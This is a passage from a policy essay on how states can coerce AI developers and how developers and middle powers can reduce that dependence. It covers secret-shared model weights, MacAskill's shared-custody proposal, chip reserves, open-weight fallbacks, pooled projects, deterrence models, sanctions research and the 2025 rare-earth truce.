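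Whoever creates the key knows all of it at first. Some versions of the scheme let holders check that their shares fit together, but no check can prove that the creator did not keep a copy. The key is exposed again when holders combine their shares on a computer. Threshold cryptography avoids this second exposure by letting holders decrypt a file jointly without assembling the key. *Thetacrypt* (2025) describes software for this and notes that the US standards agency NIST is standardising such methods.

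All these arrangements protect the weights only while they are stored. Once enough holders agree, the weights are decrypted and loaded onto chips in a data centre under some state's jurisdiction. If the model runs continuously, the weights stay there in usable form, whatever the holders do with their shares.

In principle, several parties could run a model without any of them having all its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses giving each party a different part of the model, and also computing directly on secret shares or encrypted weights. If a model were divided among five parties, all five would be needed to run it, so someone would have to coerce all five to obtain the model but only one to stop it. Computing on encrypted weights takes too much extra computation to be a practical way to serve a frontier model yet, so someone must still trust the place where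 the model runs.

### MacAskill's proposal for shared custody

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes dividing custody among states. The note was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Nine founding members would run a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chip production.

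Under MacAskill's plan for an international project to develop AGI, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and half of the project's data centres. To keep the United States from taking over, the project would encrypt the model weights and give a part to each founding member, if this is technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Their leaders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Another version of the note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's method for dividing the weights. MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished and has become more hesitant about such a project since he first wrote it.

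With nine holders and a threshold of six, a coercer needs six members' shares to decrypt the weights, or four members to withhold theirs to block decryption. Each country has one share, so in principle the United States, the strongest member, cannot use its majority of votes to do either.

Requiring several members' shares to decrypt the weights works less well if the United States defects while a model is running. Half of the project's chips would be on American soil, with decrypted weights on them, and American officials could take the weights from those machines without the other members' shares. MacAskill included the shutdown switches to guard against this, but a switch triggered by a signal from abroad fails if the host cuts the network connection first. Chips with hardware licences would be better, because they would stop if the other members refused to renew the licences, but O'Gara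 and colleagues regard making hardware tamper-proof against states as an unsolved problem. Once officials have copied the weights to other American chips, stopping the project's own chips is no longer enough.

Another difficulty is that the Five Eyes countries hold five of the nine shares, one short of the threshold for decryption. If they act together, the other four countries can block decryption only if all four refuse, and all four depend on the United States for part of their defence. Adding countries with weaker ties to Washington would make the check stronger, but it would probably also make the United States less willing to join.

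The plan also assumes that no one already has a complete, unencrypted copy of the weights. MacAskill would have the project hire one or more AI companies to develop the model, and their engineers would normally save unencrypted versions during training. Anyone who found a forgotten backup could use the model without the nine shares. The project would therefore have to divide the key before training began and encrypt every saved version from the start. The scheme would not be convincing for an existing model, because the company could not prove that it had deleted every earlier copy.

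Finally, a member could use a shutdown switch as a threat. The note does not specify how many members must agree to use one. If each can act alone, a single government could stop the project until it got a larger share of the profits, and an outside power could stop it by coercing only one of the nine. If four members must agree, no country can make this threat alone, but a defecting host could keep the switches from being used by winning over five of the other eight members.

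MacAskill's alternative is for each member to own a fraction of the GPUs and be able to destroy only its own. This limits the damage one member can do but weakens the check on the United States. If ownership followed the proposed equity shares, the other eight founding members together could destroy only 15 per cent of the chips. Destruction is also a clumsy threat, because a member can carry it out only once and loses its own property. A switch that pauses the chips is safer after a false alarm, but it is more useful to a member seeking concessions, because that member can offer to turn them back on.

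## Reducing dependence on any one state

Even with its weights safely in its own custody, a developer still needs chips and a place to run them if a state withdraws its support. Resilience is how much useful work continues, and for how long, after a supplier or state withdraws. If $u(t)$ is the share of normal work that still gets done $t$ days after the withdrawal, the average over $T$ days is

$$\bar u = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T u(t)\,dt .$$

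Suppose a hospital network loses access to a foreign AI model that it uses to summarise patient records, and needs 60 days to bring in an equivalent. Without a fallback, the network produces a third of its usual summaries over the first 90 days. If a weaker model takes over after two days and handles 70 per cent of the work until the replacement arrives, the average rises to 78 per cent. But the average can hide a dangerous gap, because the network might tolerate two days without summaries but not two days without software that detects intruders.

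Self-sufficiency means needing no foreign supplier. If the hospitals used only a domestic model that handled 60 per cent of the work, a foreign government could not interrupt their service. But they would get less done than the network with the fallback, even during the 90 days of the dispute, and much less in every ordinary month. They would also depend entirely on their own government.

### What a developer can do

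A developer can keep chips in reserve. Suppose it has 100,000 and wants to keep pace with its rivals through six months without deliveries. If the rivals' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by 58 per cent in six months, so the developer needs 58,000 chips in reserve. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-GPU cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so the reserve would cost roughly $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. Stored chips lose value as better ones come out, and most developers would rather use them immediately, which leaves no reserve.

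Keeping an existing cluster running is cheaper. If 10 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster fail each year, 20,000 spares would keep it at full size for two years, although rivals would still pull ahead. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) suggests that middle powers, meaning countries with substantial economies but without the AI resources of the United States or China, buy and maintain such stocks jointly. They would have to buy the chips before a dispute, because stockpiled chips need the same export licences as any others.

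Buying from several chip designers protects against a problem that affects only one of them. The developer has to adapt and test its software for each design, which can take months. The benefit also depends on who manufactures the chips. Suppose that two designers use the same foundry, and that in any year the foundry has a 4 per cent chance of being unable to deliver. Each designer also has a separate 5 per cent chance of being cut off for its own reasons. The chance of losing any one designer's chips is then

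$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.95 = 8.8\% .$$

If the two sources were fully independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 8.8 per cent squared, or about 0.8 per cent. With a shared foundry it is

$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.05^2 = 4.2\% ,$$

which is more than five times as high. Adding a third designer at the same foundry only reduces it to 4.0 per cent. The developer would gain much more from a second foundry.

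This is close to the real situation, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Switching from Nvidia to another American designer helps if officials send a restrictive letter to Nvidia alone, but not if Taiwan's factories stop or Washington restricts every chip above a certain performance. A chip designed and made in China would depend less on Taiwan and Washington, but it would probably be slower and would give Beijing influence over the developer.

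Renting from several cloud providers also reduces dependence on any one state, provided they are under different governments. It can take effect within days if the developer already has contracts and spare capacity. A developer can avoid paying for idle machines by running its service in several countries all the time. If it splits capacity equally among three countries and one government closes the local site, it loses a third of its capacity. But this also puts a copy of the weights within reach of each government.

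A relocation plan also needs testing. Suppose a suspension would start to cause serious harm after three days, and a developer believes it can move in five, leaving a gap of two days. In a drill, it discovers that the second provider's chips need different software and that the move takes 19 days, so the gap is actually 16 days. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests for security-critical work. They also point out that many organisations have already taken on several suppliers because AI companies frequently change their products and terms, so protection against coercion may add less to their costs than it seems.

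### Foreign reactions to the June 2026 order

Allied governments had little warning that they might need such plans. After the US government's order took Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, told allies in a published comment that the United States had shown it could use access to AI as a foreign policy tool.

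Five days after the order, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on countries' efforts to control their own AI. The resulting memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, reports that the international reaction was mostly about the American "kill switch" and much less about the danger that had prompted its use. If so, the order weakened the case abroad for shared safety rules, because other governments saw American control as the main danger.

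The US government itself has taken similar precautions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the president told American national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from diverse suppliers.

### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe paid for Galileo because the United States could deny it the GPS signal in a crisis. Until 2000, the United States had also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. No European country had lost GPS, and the United States had good reason to keep supplying its allies. But Europe's worry was reasonable, because a promise of access is hardest to rely on in a serious quarrel, when an ally most needs it. A state may reasonably pay for a second system if losing the service would do great harm, even if it thinks the loss is unlikely.

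Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because the models belong to private firms with obligations to shareholders and creditors. But those firms earn growing revenue abroad and would lobby against a cut-off, whereas GPS is free, so Washington would lose no sales by denying it. The June order showed that a government can override the firms' commercial interests, at least for a few weeks.

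The comparison with satellite navigation is weaker as a guide to what allies should build. Galileo's first services began in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading GPS, and they were still useful because navigation had changed slowly. The chips in an AI data centre become outdated within a few years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, while Europe's, Russia's and China's navigation systems together cost tens of billions.

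A phone can receive signals from several navigation systems at once, so a second system improves the service even when nobody cuts off the first. A second AI model can be useful in the same way, but a company has to test it and adapt its software before relying on it. Europe had companies that could build navigation satellites, but it has no equivalent supply of leading AI chips.

### Options for states

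States can reduce their dependence in cheaper ways than building a second Galileo. The delays in the table are rough estimates, except for the EU's planned date.

| Option | How it helps | Cost | Delay | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small domestic centre for running models | Keeps essential services going | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars (Woodward and Rogoyski) | One to three years | Foreign chips and usually foreign models |
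| Large domestic centres | Allow more training and use at home | EU programme of about €30 billion for up to seven (Brookings) | First ones around mid-2028 | Foreign chips, spare parts and software |
| Access treaty | Gives notice, exemptions and remedies | Little money, but possibly political concessions | Months to years of negotiation | The supplier government's willingness to keep its word |
| Open-weight fallback | Replaces a withdrawn model with a stored one | Roughly $2 million to $3 million in hardware for one large model, plus staff | Days if tested in advance | Foreign chips and future model releases |
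| Pooled frontier project | Gives members a model of their own | Billions per training run and about $20 billion per cluster by 2028 (Abecassis and colleagues) | Several years | American chips and the other members |

Even a capable middle power such as the United Kingdom remains far from the frontier. Its public AI computing capacity grew roughly tenfold in the year after January 2025. Yet its main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can pay for ways to run and test models, but cannot secure continued access to American models on its own.

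Domestic data centres also tend to shift a country's dependence to another part of the supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects had foreign partners, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. Japan's Noetra, a project to develop AI for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs.

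Even so, it is worthwhile for a country to depend on chip supply instead of cloud access, because it then has months rather than hours to respond to a cut-off. But its developers may be more exposed to their own government, which decides who gets time on the public machines and can take it away.

### Can a treaty guarantee access?

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they take effect, exemptions for allies, and remedies. An agreement that guaranteed only notice would still help. With 30 days' notice, a country that needs 20 days to switch to another model could do so before losing access, even though the supplier government could still decide to end access at any time.

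It is hard to ensure that a supplier government keeps its word. A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance says that other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Assurances therefore matter less than what each side could withhold from the other. A country may have minerals, cheap energy or a large market to bargain with, but it may be able to use that leverage only once before companies find other suppliers. Countries without such leverage have little hope of a good agreement.

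Access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export terms and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an arrangement for a large AI campus. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, reported by Reuters, which says that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, cannot be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a project among American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

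### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country or company that has stored a model's published weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws its service. The fallback is much better than it was a few years ago. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities a week later. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

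| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control through 41 known browser-engine flaws | None | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attack completed | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 for the strongest |

The closed models ran with their safeguards off, so they did better than their ordinary versions would have. The tests also covered only hacking, where Woodward and Rogoyski found a larger gap than in general use. Developers have since released newer models of both kinds.

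Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models vary, even within one source. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that some open models nearly matched closed ones on certain capabilities after three months, but their comparison of national strategies put released open models more than six months behind. Both may be true, since the gap depends on the task. Six months may hardly matter to a hospital that summarises records, but it could matter a great deal to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

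A government can forbid its own developers to publish their next model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that no single country's restrictions are likely to contain the spread of open weights, because copying is easy and developers publish from several countries. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s failed for similar reasons, and the US government had largely dismantled them by 2000. The comparison is imperfect because programmers could write encryption software on ordinary computers, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. If those companies stop publishing, people can still fall back on the weights they have, but those weights will slowly become outdated.

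Both of the states where most of these companies are based could restrict the supply. China could stop its developers from publishing if someone used their models against Chinese interests. In July 2026, reports said the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. If Washington restricted both these models and closed American ones, the same government could cut a dependent country off from its first choice and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the weights locally, because a download site or hosted service can also close.

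A stored model file is useless without machines to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. A study cited by Gomes found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs on offer. Smaller models run on ordinary servers or even home computers, but they can do less. Someone also has to check the model and maintain its safeguards, which a user can remove with a few dozen training examples. Licences can also restrict use. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses.

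Gomes would guard against misuse with checks built into chips and supervised by an international body, instead of restricting publication. This might keep more models available. But whoever controlled the checks could also stop a country from running its fallback, so the body would need to be independent of the states that make the chips.

### A pooled frontier project

Abecassis and colleagues argue that only a joint project can give middle powers a frontier model without making them dependent on the United States or China. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so a group of countries can share a cost that none could afford alone. They project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, on top of $20.6 billion for the computing cluster. The project would also pool researchers and data, and concentrate on promising methods instead of trying to match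 American spending. It could be modeled partly on Airbus and the particle physics laboratory CERN, and would leave members with trained people and better infrastructure even if it never reached the frontier.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people born elsewhere who have settled in America, and it does not show how many would leave. The cost estimates may also be too low. The projection for a leading training run in 2026 is about $1.1 billion, but an endnote reports that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5 billion to $10 billion by then. The blueprint expected five large European computing sites by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first around mid-2028.

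A more basic problem is that the project depends on American hardware. One endnote says that enough computing power means, in practice, American-made GPUs. Another says that the plan for European computing sites assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it sold by American companies, and that reducing this dependence would require parallel investment in semiconductors. The project would therefore need the US government's permission to buy its equipment, even though it aims to become independent of that government.

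The project would still be useful, because once members had trained a model and installed their chips, they could keep using the model even if they were refused further deliveries. But without new chips they would soon fall behind rivals that kept adding them, as any developer would, so the project could guarantee its members a good model but not a frontier model for long.

Washington might also try to stop the project early. Brookings lists possible responses, including licence conditions on GPUs, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and trade measures on semiconductors. The Stanford programme's memo adds that the United States could try to draw countries away by offering them separate deals. If eight countries agreed to pay $5 billion each and three left for better terms, the other five would have to pay $8 billion each, which might persuade another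 to leave.

Members could threaten to withhold European lithography machines or Korean memory in return, but Brookings advises against presenting these as weapons because that would invite confrontation. It recommends binding purchase commitments and a rule that no single member can block major decisions. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery and customers who had placed orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American providers.

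On 2 December 2026, seven countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, launched a smaller European project, the European Future AI Initiative, in Paris. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, it has more than €1 billion in promised resources, including computing time and engineering support. The countries are considering providing 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The American chip designer AMD is a founding partner. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the initiative's research lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

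The lab plans to study models of the physical world and new training methods, so it fits the blueprint's advice to bet on promising research. It is too small to test whether a coalition can build and maintain a frontier model. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that eight European companies promised joint AI projects at the same summit. The French developer Mistral and ASML agreed to expand computing capacity, but Macron said the budgets and timetables were still open, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*.

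### Importing, specialising or spreading the risk

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should import American systems and stop trying to reach the frontier themselves. He agrees with the blueprint that frontier AI matters, because companies, governments and defenders with weaker models may lose to rivals with slightly better ones. But he expects American computing capacity to grow faster than anyone else's. He especially fears a national project that fails slowly, because the ministers who funded it will keep waiting for results and may push companies to use an inferior model. Leicht discloses that he co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies.

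Leicht separates three risks for importing countries. Suppliers may raise prices, which a country can resist by making it easy to switch suppliers. They may reduce access when computing power is short, so the country needs providers in several places and some data centres of its own. A foreign government may also cut off access completely, but Leicht considers this unlikely because it would badly damage the exporting country's reputation and companies. He would still keep secure domestic systems for national security and support a developer such as Mistral as a joint European fallback.

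His proposal costs much less than the blueprint and gives a country better models sooner. But it relies on agreements with American companies that the US government can override, as it did with Anthropic's contracts in June 2026. The fallback developer would also need enough customers to survive in normal times, when most potential customers would be buying better American models.

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes four approaches for countries in different positions (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026).

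| Approach | What a country does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes essential in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, through ASML | It is hard to predict which part will matter, and foreign buyers may acquire the company |
| Align | Commits to the United States or China in return for access | United Arab Emirates | The larger partner may change its priorities |
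| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power | European Union | Members must agree and keep to their commitments |
| Hedge | Combines several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity | Japan | Systems are complicated to connect, and all the suppliers' governments may become suspicious |

Countries can combine these approaches. The Netherlands, for example, specialises in lithography and shares resources through the EU. But a country that fully aligns with the United States may have to give up the Chinese suppliers it would need to hedge. Chatham House recommends that countries that hedge reserve money and negotiate alternative partnerships in advance, so they can change suppliers quickly.

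Woodward and Rogoyski propose that a country negotiate access to frontier models and keep an open-weight model ready on domestic machines. It would also pool resources with its neighbours, train specialists and continue to invest in ordinary cybersecurity. They think a poorer country almost certainly gains more protection from spending on the security of essential services than from training a model. Like Leicht, they accept that most countries will import frontier AI, but their plan relies more on a fallback that each country can run itself.

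The disagreement with the blueprint depends largely on how often a slightly older model is good enough. If it usually is, a country can meet most of its needs with stored weights and a modest data centre. If economic competition and defence require the newest model, the country remains vulnerable to an exporter withdrawing access, and a pooled project becomes easier to justify despite its cost. Governments can investigate this by giving older and newer models the same work, such as checking tax returns or finding flaws in hospital software. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building the capacity to test models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than a frontier training run.

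## Deterring coercion

Reserve chips, stored open-weight models and a contract with a second cloud provider limit the harm when a state cuts a developer off. They may also deter the state from trying, since officials have less reason to make a threat they expect to fail.

### Denial and punishment

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, as strong border defences do. Deterrence by punishment makes the attacker expect retaliation even if the attack succeeds, as a nuclear force aimed at the attacker's cities does. A developer that rents compute abroad could use denial by having a tested plan to move to another country. Its home government could use punishment by threatening to restrict the host state's exports.

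A threat to punish is often hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts the punisher too and comes too late to prevent the attack. Thomas Schelling studied how to make such threats believable. A government can do so by making it harder for itself to back down, for instance with a law that makes retaliation automatic. It must also convince the other side that it won't be punished if it doesn't attack.

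Pressure on an AI developer differs from a missile attack in ways that matter for both methods. It is usually clear who made the threat. Investigators may need months to trace malware in a data centre, but a licence refusal normally has an official's name on it. Some states avoid leaving such evidence. After Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in 2021, China informally restricted Lithuanian goods and pressed European firms not to use Lithuanian components, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization in 2022 and suspended it in 2024.

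Deciding which acts deserve punishment is also hard. A state that recalls a model or demands a company's records will say it is enforcing its law, and it may be right. A developer's home government threatens ordinary regulators if it promises to retaliate against every such order, but if it limits the threat to open hostility, a coercing state can present its demand as regulation to avoid retaliation.

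Coercion often comes in small steps, which Schelling called salami tactics. A ministry might ask a data centre for its customer records, then limit how many chips foreign customers can rent, then require a filter on one developer's chatbot. No single step is worth a trade dispute. Another government can say in advance which demands it will respond to, such as any demand for a copy of the weights, but foreign officials then learn how far they can safely go.

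Retaliation usually hurts the retaliating state's own firms. If the EU restricted American cloud services to punish a cut-off, European companies would lose services they rely on. Governments therefore look for targets that limit this harm. IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* (2026) describes a panel at which Cecilia Malmström, a former EU trade commissioner, recalled the EU's response to American steel tariffs in 2018. She said the EU imposed duties on bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles, which sent a political signal at little cost to European consumers. AI chips are harder for European companies to replace than bourbon is for consumers.

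A company cannot punish a state in any of these ways. It cannot raise tariffs or close a market, though it can sue, tell the public or build its next data centre elsewhere, all of which officials may dislike. On its own, it therefore deters mostly by denial. To threaten punishment it needs a government, which will weigh the company's problem against everything else it wants from the coercing state.

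Even if nobody would retaliate, a state may hold back from coercion because it would hurt itself, which the political scientist Joseph Nye called entanglement. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* considers a future in which the United States and China share their best models only with trusted partners, and advises middle powers to embed themselves so deeply in a superpower's supply chains or alliances that cutting them off would do the superpower too much harm. A developer can do the same on a small scale. If a host state's hospitals and tax office run on the developer's models, closing the local data centre hurts them as well. But a government that depends on a model has more reason to want custody of it.

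### When a threat pays

A short calculation shows how denial and punishment work. Suppose a state gains $B$ if its target yields. If the target refuses, the state pays a cost $C$, which might include lost trade, a defeat in court or the embarrassment of backing down. Let $p$ be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the target will yield. The expected gain from making the threat is

$$pB - (1-p)C ,$$

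which is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C} .$$

With $B = 10$ and $C = 4$, the state expects to gain from the threat if it thinks the chance $p$ that the target will yield is more than 29 per cent. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, its expected gain is 3, so it makes the threat. If the developer arranges a second provider and the chance falls to 20 per cent, the state expects to lose 1.2 and has no reason to make the threat. This is deterrence by denial, which lowers $p$. Deterrence by punishment raises $C$. If allies promise retaliation that brings $C$ to 15, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, and a state that puts the chance at 50 per cent does not make the threat.

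Timing also matters, because a penalty that applies only if the target refuses does not punish a threat that succeeds at once. If the state also incurs a penalty $R$ for making the threat, whether or not the target gives in, the threshold becomes $(C+R)/(B+C)$. The table compares these cases, with $B = 10$ throughout.

| Case | Threshold for $p$ |
|---|---|
| Refusal costs the state 4 | 29% |
| Refusal costs the state 15 | 60% |
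| Refusal costs 4, plus a penalty of 3 if the target refuses | 41% |
| Refusal costs 4, plus a penalty of 3 for making the threat at all | 50% |
| Refusal costs 4, but carrying out the threat earns the state a reputation worth 3 | 9% |

The last row shows the effect of repeated dealings, which the basic calculation leaves out. A state that expects to deal with many developers may carry out an unprofitable threat against the first so that the others give in. Judge Lin described this motive in finding that the US government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. A developer that gives in also gains a reputation for doing so, which raises the $p$ that officials will use next time.

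The calculation also assumes that the state judges $p$ correctly. A reserve of chips that officials don't know about reduces the harm from a cut-off but can't deter them from threatening one. To deter threats, a developer therefore has to reveal some of its preparations, which shows officials where to apply more pressure. A state that underestimates a developer's resolve may also start a dispute in which both sides lose.

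A minister who threatens a developer may win votes by looking tough, even if the developer refuses, while the state's exporters bear the cost of retaliation. $C$ may then be close to zero for the minister, and retaliation deters only if the exporters can pressure the minister to take their losses into account.

### What the record of sanctions shows

The best-known attempt to measure how often economic pressure works is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. The third edition (2007) found 70 successes in 204 attempts, or 34 per cent. The rate was 51 per cent when the sanctioning state wanted only a modest change of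 policy, and 31 per cent when it wanted a change of government.

Robert Pape challenged an earlier edition in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). That edition listed 40 successes among 115 cases, and he accepted only five. Of the other 35, he thought that force or the threat of it had decided 18, that the target had not conceded in eight, that six were trade disputes and that three were too unclear to judge. By his count, sanctions succeeded in less than 5 per cent of cases. With $B = 10$, a threat with so little chance of success is worth making only if the state loses less than about half a unit when the target refuses, so governments that keep imposing sanctions must either expect better odds or want something else from them.

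Much of the disagreement is about which disputes to count. Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace war in major political disputes, so he had reason to exclude disputes over trade. Those may be the more useful comparison for an AI developer, because officials who want a filter changed or a licence condition accepted are making a modest demand, closer to the cases in which Hufbauer and his colleagues found sanctions most successful.

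Both counts also miss threats that worked before anyone imposed a sanction. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets who expect to give in eventually do better to give in early and avoid the harm, so states mostly impose sanctions on targets unusually determined to resist. He examined American pressure over economic and regulatory matters and found that disputes settled at the threat stage brought significantly larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions.

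The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical case, a state threatens 100 targets with sanctions and half yield at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 50, of which 17 yield. A study of only the imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 34 per cent, though 67 per cent of the threats succeeded. The same bias affects what outsiders know about AI. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 led to a lawsuit and a long judgment, but a developer that quietly agreed to a similar request would have left no public trace.

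In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner also argued that allies concede more than adversaries do, because they expect fewer future disputes in which a concession could weaken them. States nevertheless prefer to coerce adversaries. If he is right, a developer in an allied country is an easier target than a Chinese one, and its best protection has been the coercing government's reluctance to coerce allies.

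*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models a dominant state that, in Akimitsu's summary, coordinates threats across economic relationships to extract concessions. A government with authority over a chip seller, a cloud provider and a bank can threaten to cut off all three at once, so it can demand more than a chip seller acting alone, which can threaten only to stop selling chips. The target complies as long as doing so harms it less than losing all three.

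Their *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* finds that this power grows disproportionately as a state approaches full control of an input. In a simple version, let $s$ be the share of supply that the state controls, $\theta$ the input's share of the buyer's costs, and $\sigma$ (greater than 1) a measure of how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. Losing that supply raises the logarithm of the buyer's costs by

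$$L = \frac{\theta}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-s} .$$

The logarithm on the right is 0.69 when the state controls half the supply, 2.3 at 90 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. Raising other suppliers' share from 1 to 10 per cent thus halves the harm the state can do, well before they could replace its supply. The formula assumes that buyers can partly replace a missing input with others, so it understates the harm from losing a cheap but essential input such as gallium.

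Denial also has a drawback in the second model. Each country that builds its own supply becomes safer but buys less from the others, so everyone loses some of the benefit of large shared markets. If all countries do this separately, they can end up poorer than if they had coordinated. The dominant state also loses customers, so it can gain by committing in advance to coerce less. This supports the case for published criteria and notice periods, which would somewhat limit Washington's freedom but give foreign buyers less reason to leave.

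### China's rare-earth controls and the truce of 2025

China showed in 2025 that a state under economic pressure can retaliate by restricting exports that other countries depend on. It produced 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). These metals go into powerful magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and carmakers ran short within weeks.

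The US government responded in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed in talks to approve more rare-earth exports. That month it also said it would let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, an AI chip it had restricted on national security grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described this as part of the deal on magnets.

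A larger confrontation followed in the autumn. On 29 September the export-control agency BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October Beijing announced that foreign companies, too, would need Chinese permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025), the rule also covered goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It therefore worked much like the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing planned case-by-case reviews of exports used to make advanced chips. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

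Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and both sides eased their measures against each other for a year. China suspended the October rules. The United States suspended its ownership rule and cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent. Each kept its older controls. China's April licensing system stayed in force, and Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its best at the time, would still not go to China.

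The truce has lasted through short extensions. In November 2026 the two governments extended it until 10 January 2027, and China separately suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that sales to the US military remain forbidden. China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were still about 20 per cent below their 2022 to 2024 average, according to customs data cited by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

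Counter-leverage clearly affected what each side was willing to do. China got relief on tariffs, design software and the H20, and the United States got the October rules suspended. Who deterred whom is less clear, because each government presented its own measures as a reply to the other's. China's leverage also did not prevent every new restriction. Washington issued its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, a week after the truce extension, and China still renewed the gallium suspension eight days later. Beijing may have judged the rule too small to end the truce over, or it may be saving its strongest threat for a more serious restriction.

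Using such leverage also weakens it over time. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. By the formula above, a complete Chinese cut-off would do about a third less harm if producers outside China raised their share of refining from 9 to 20 per cent. New refineries take years to build, however, and until then few other countries can respond to the United States as China did. Taiwan and the Netherlands control chokepoints at least as tight, but they depend on the United States for their defence.

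### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

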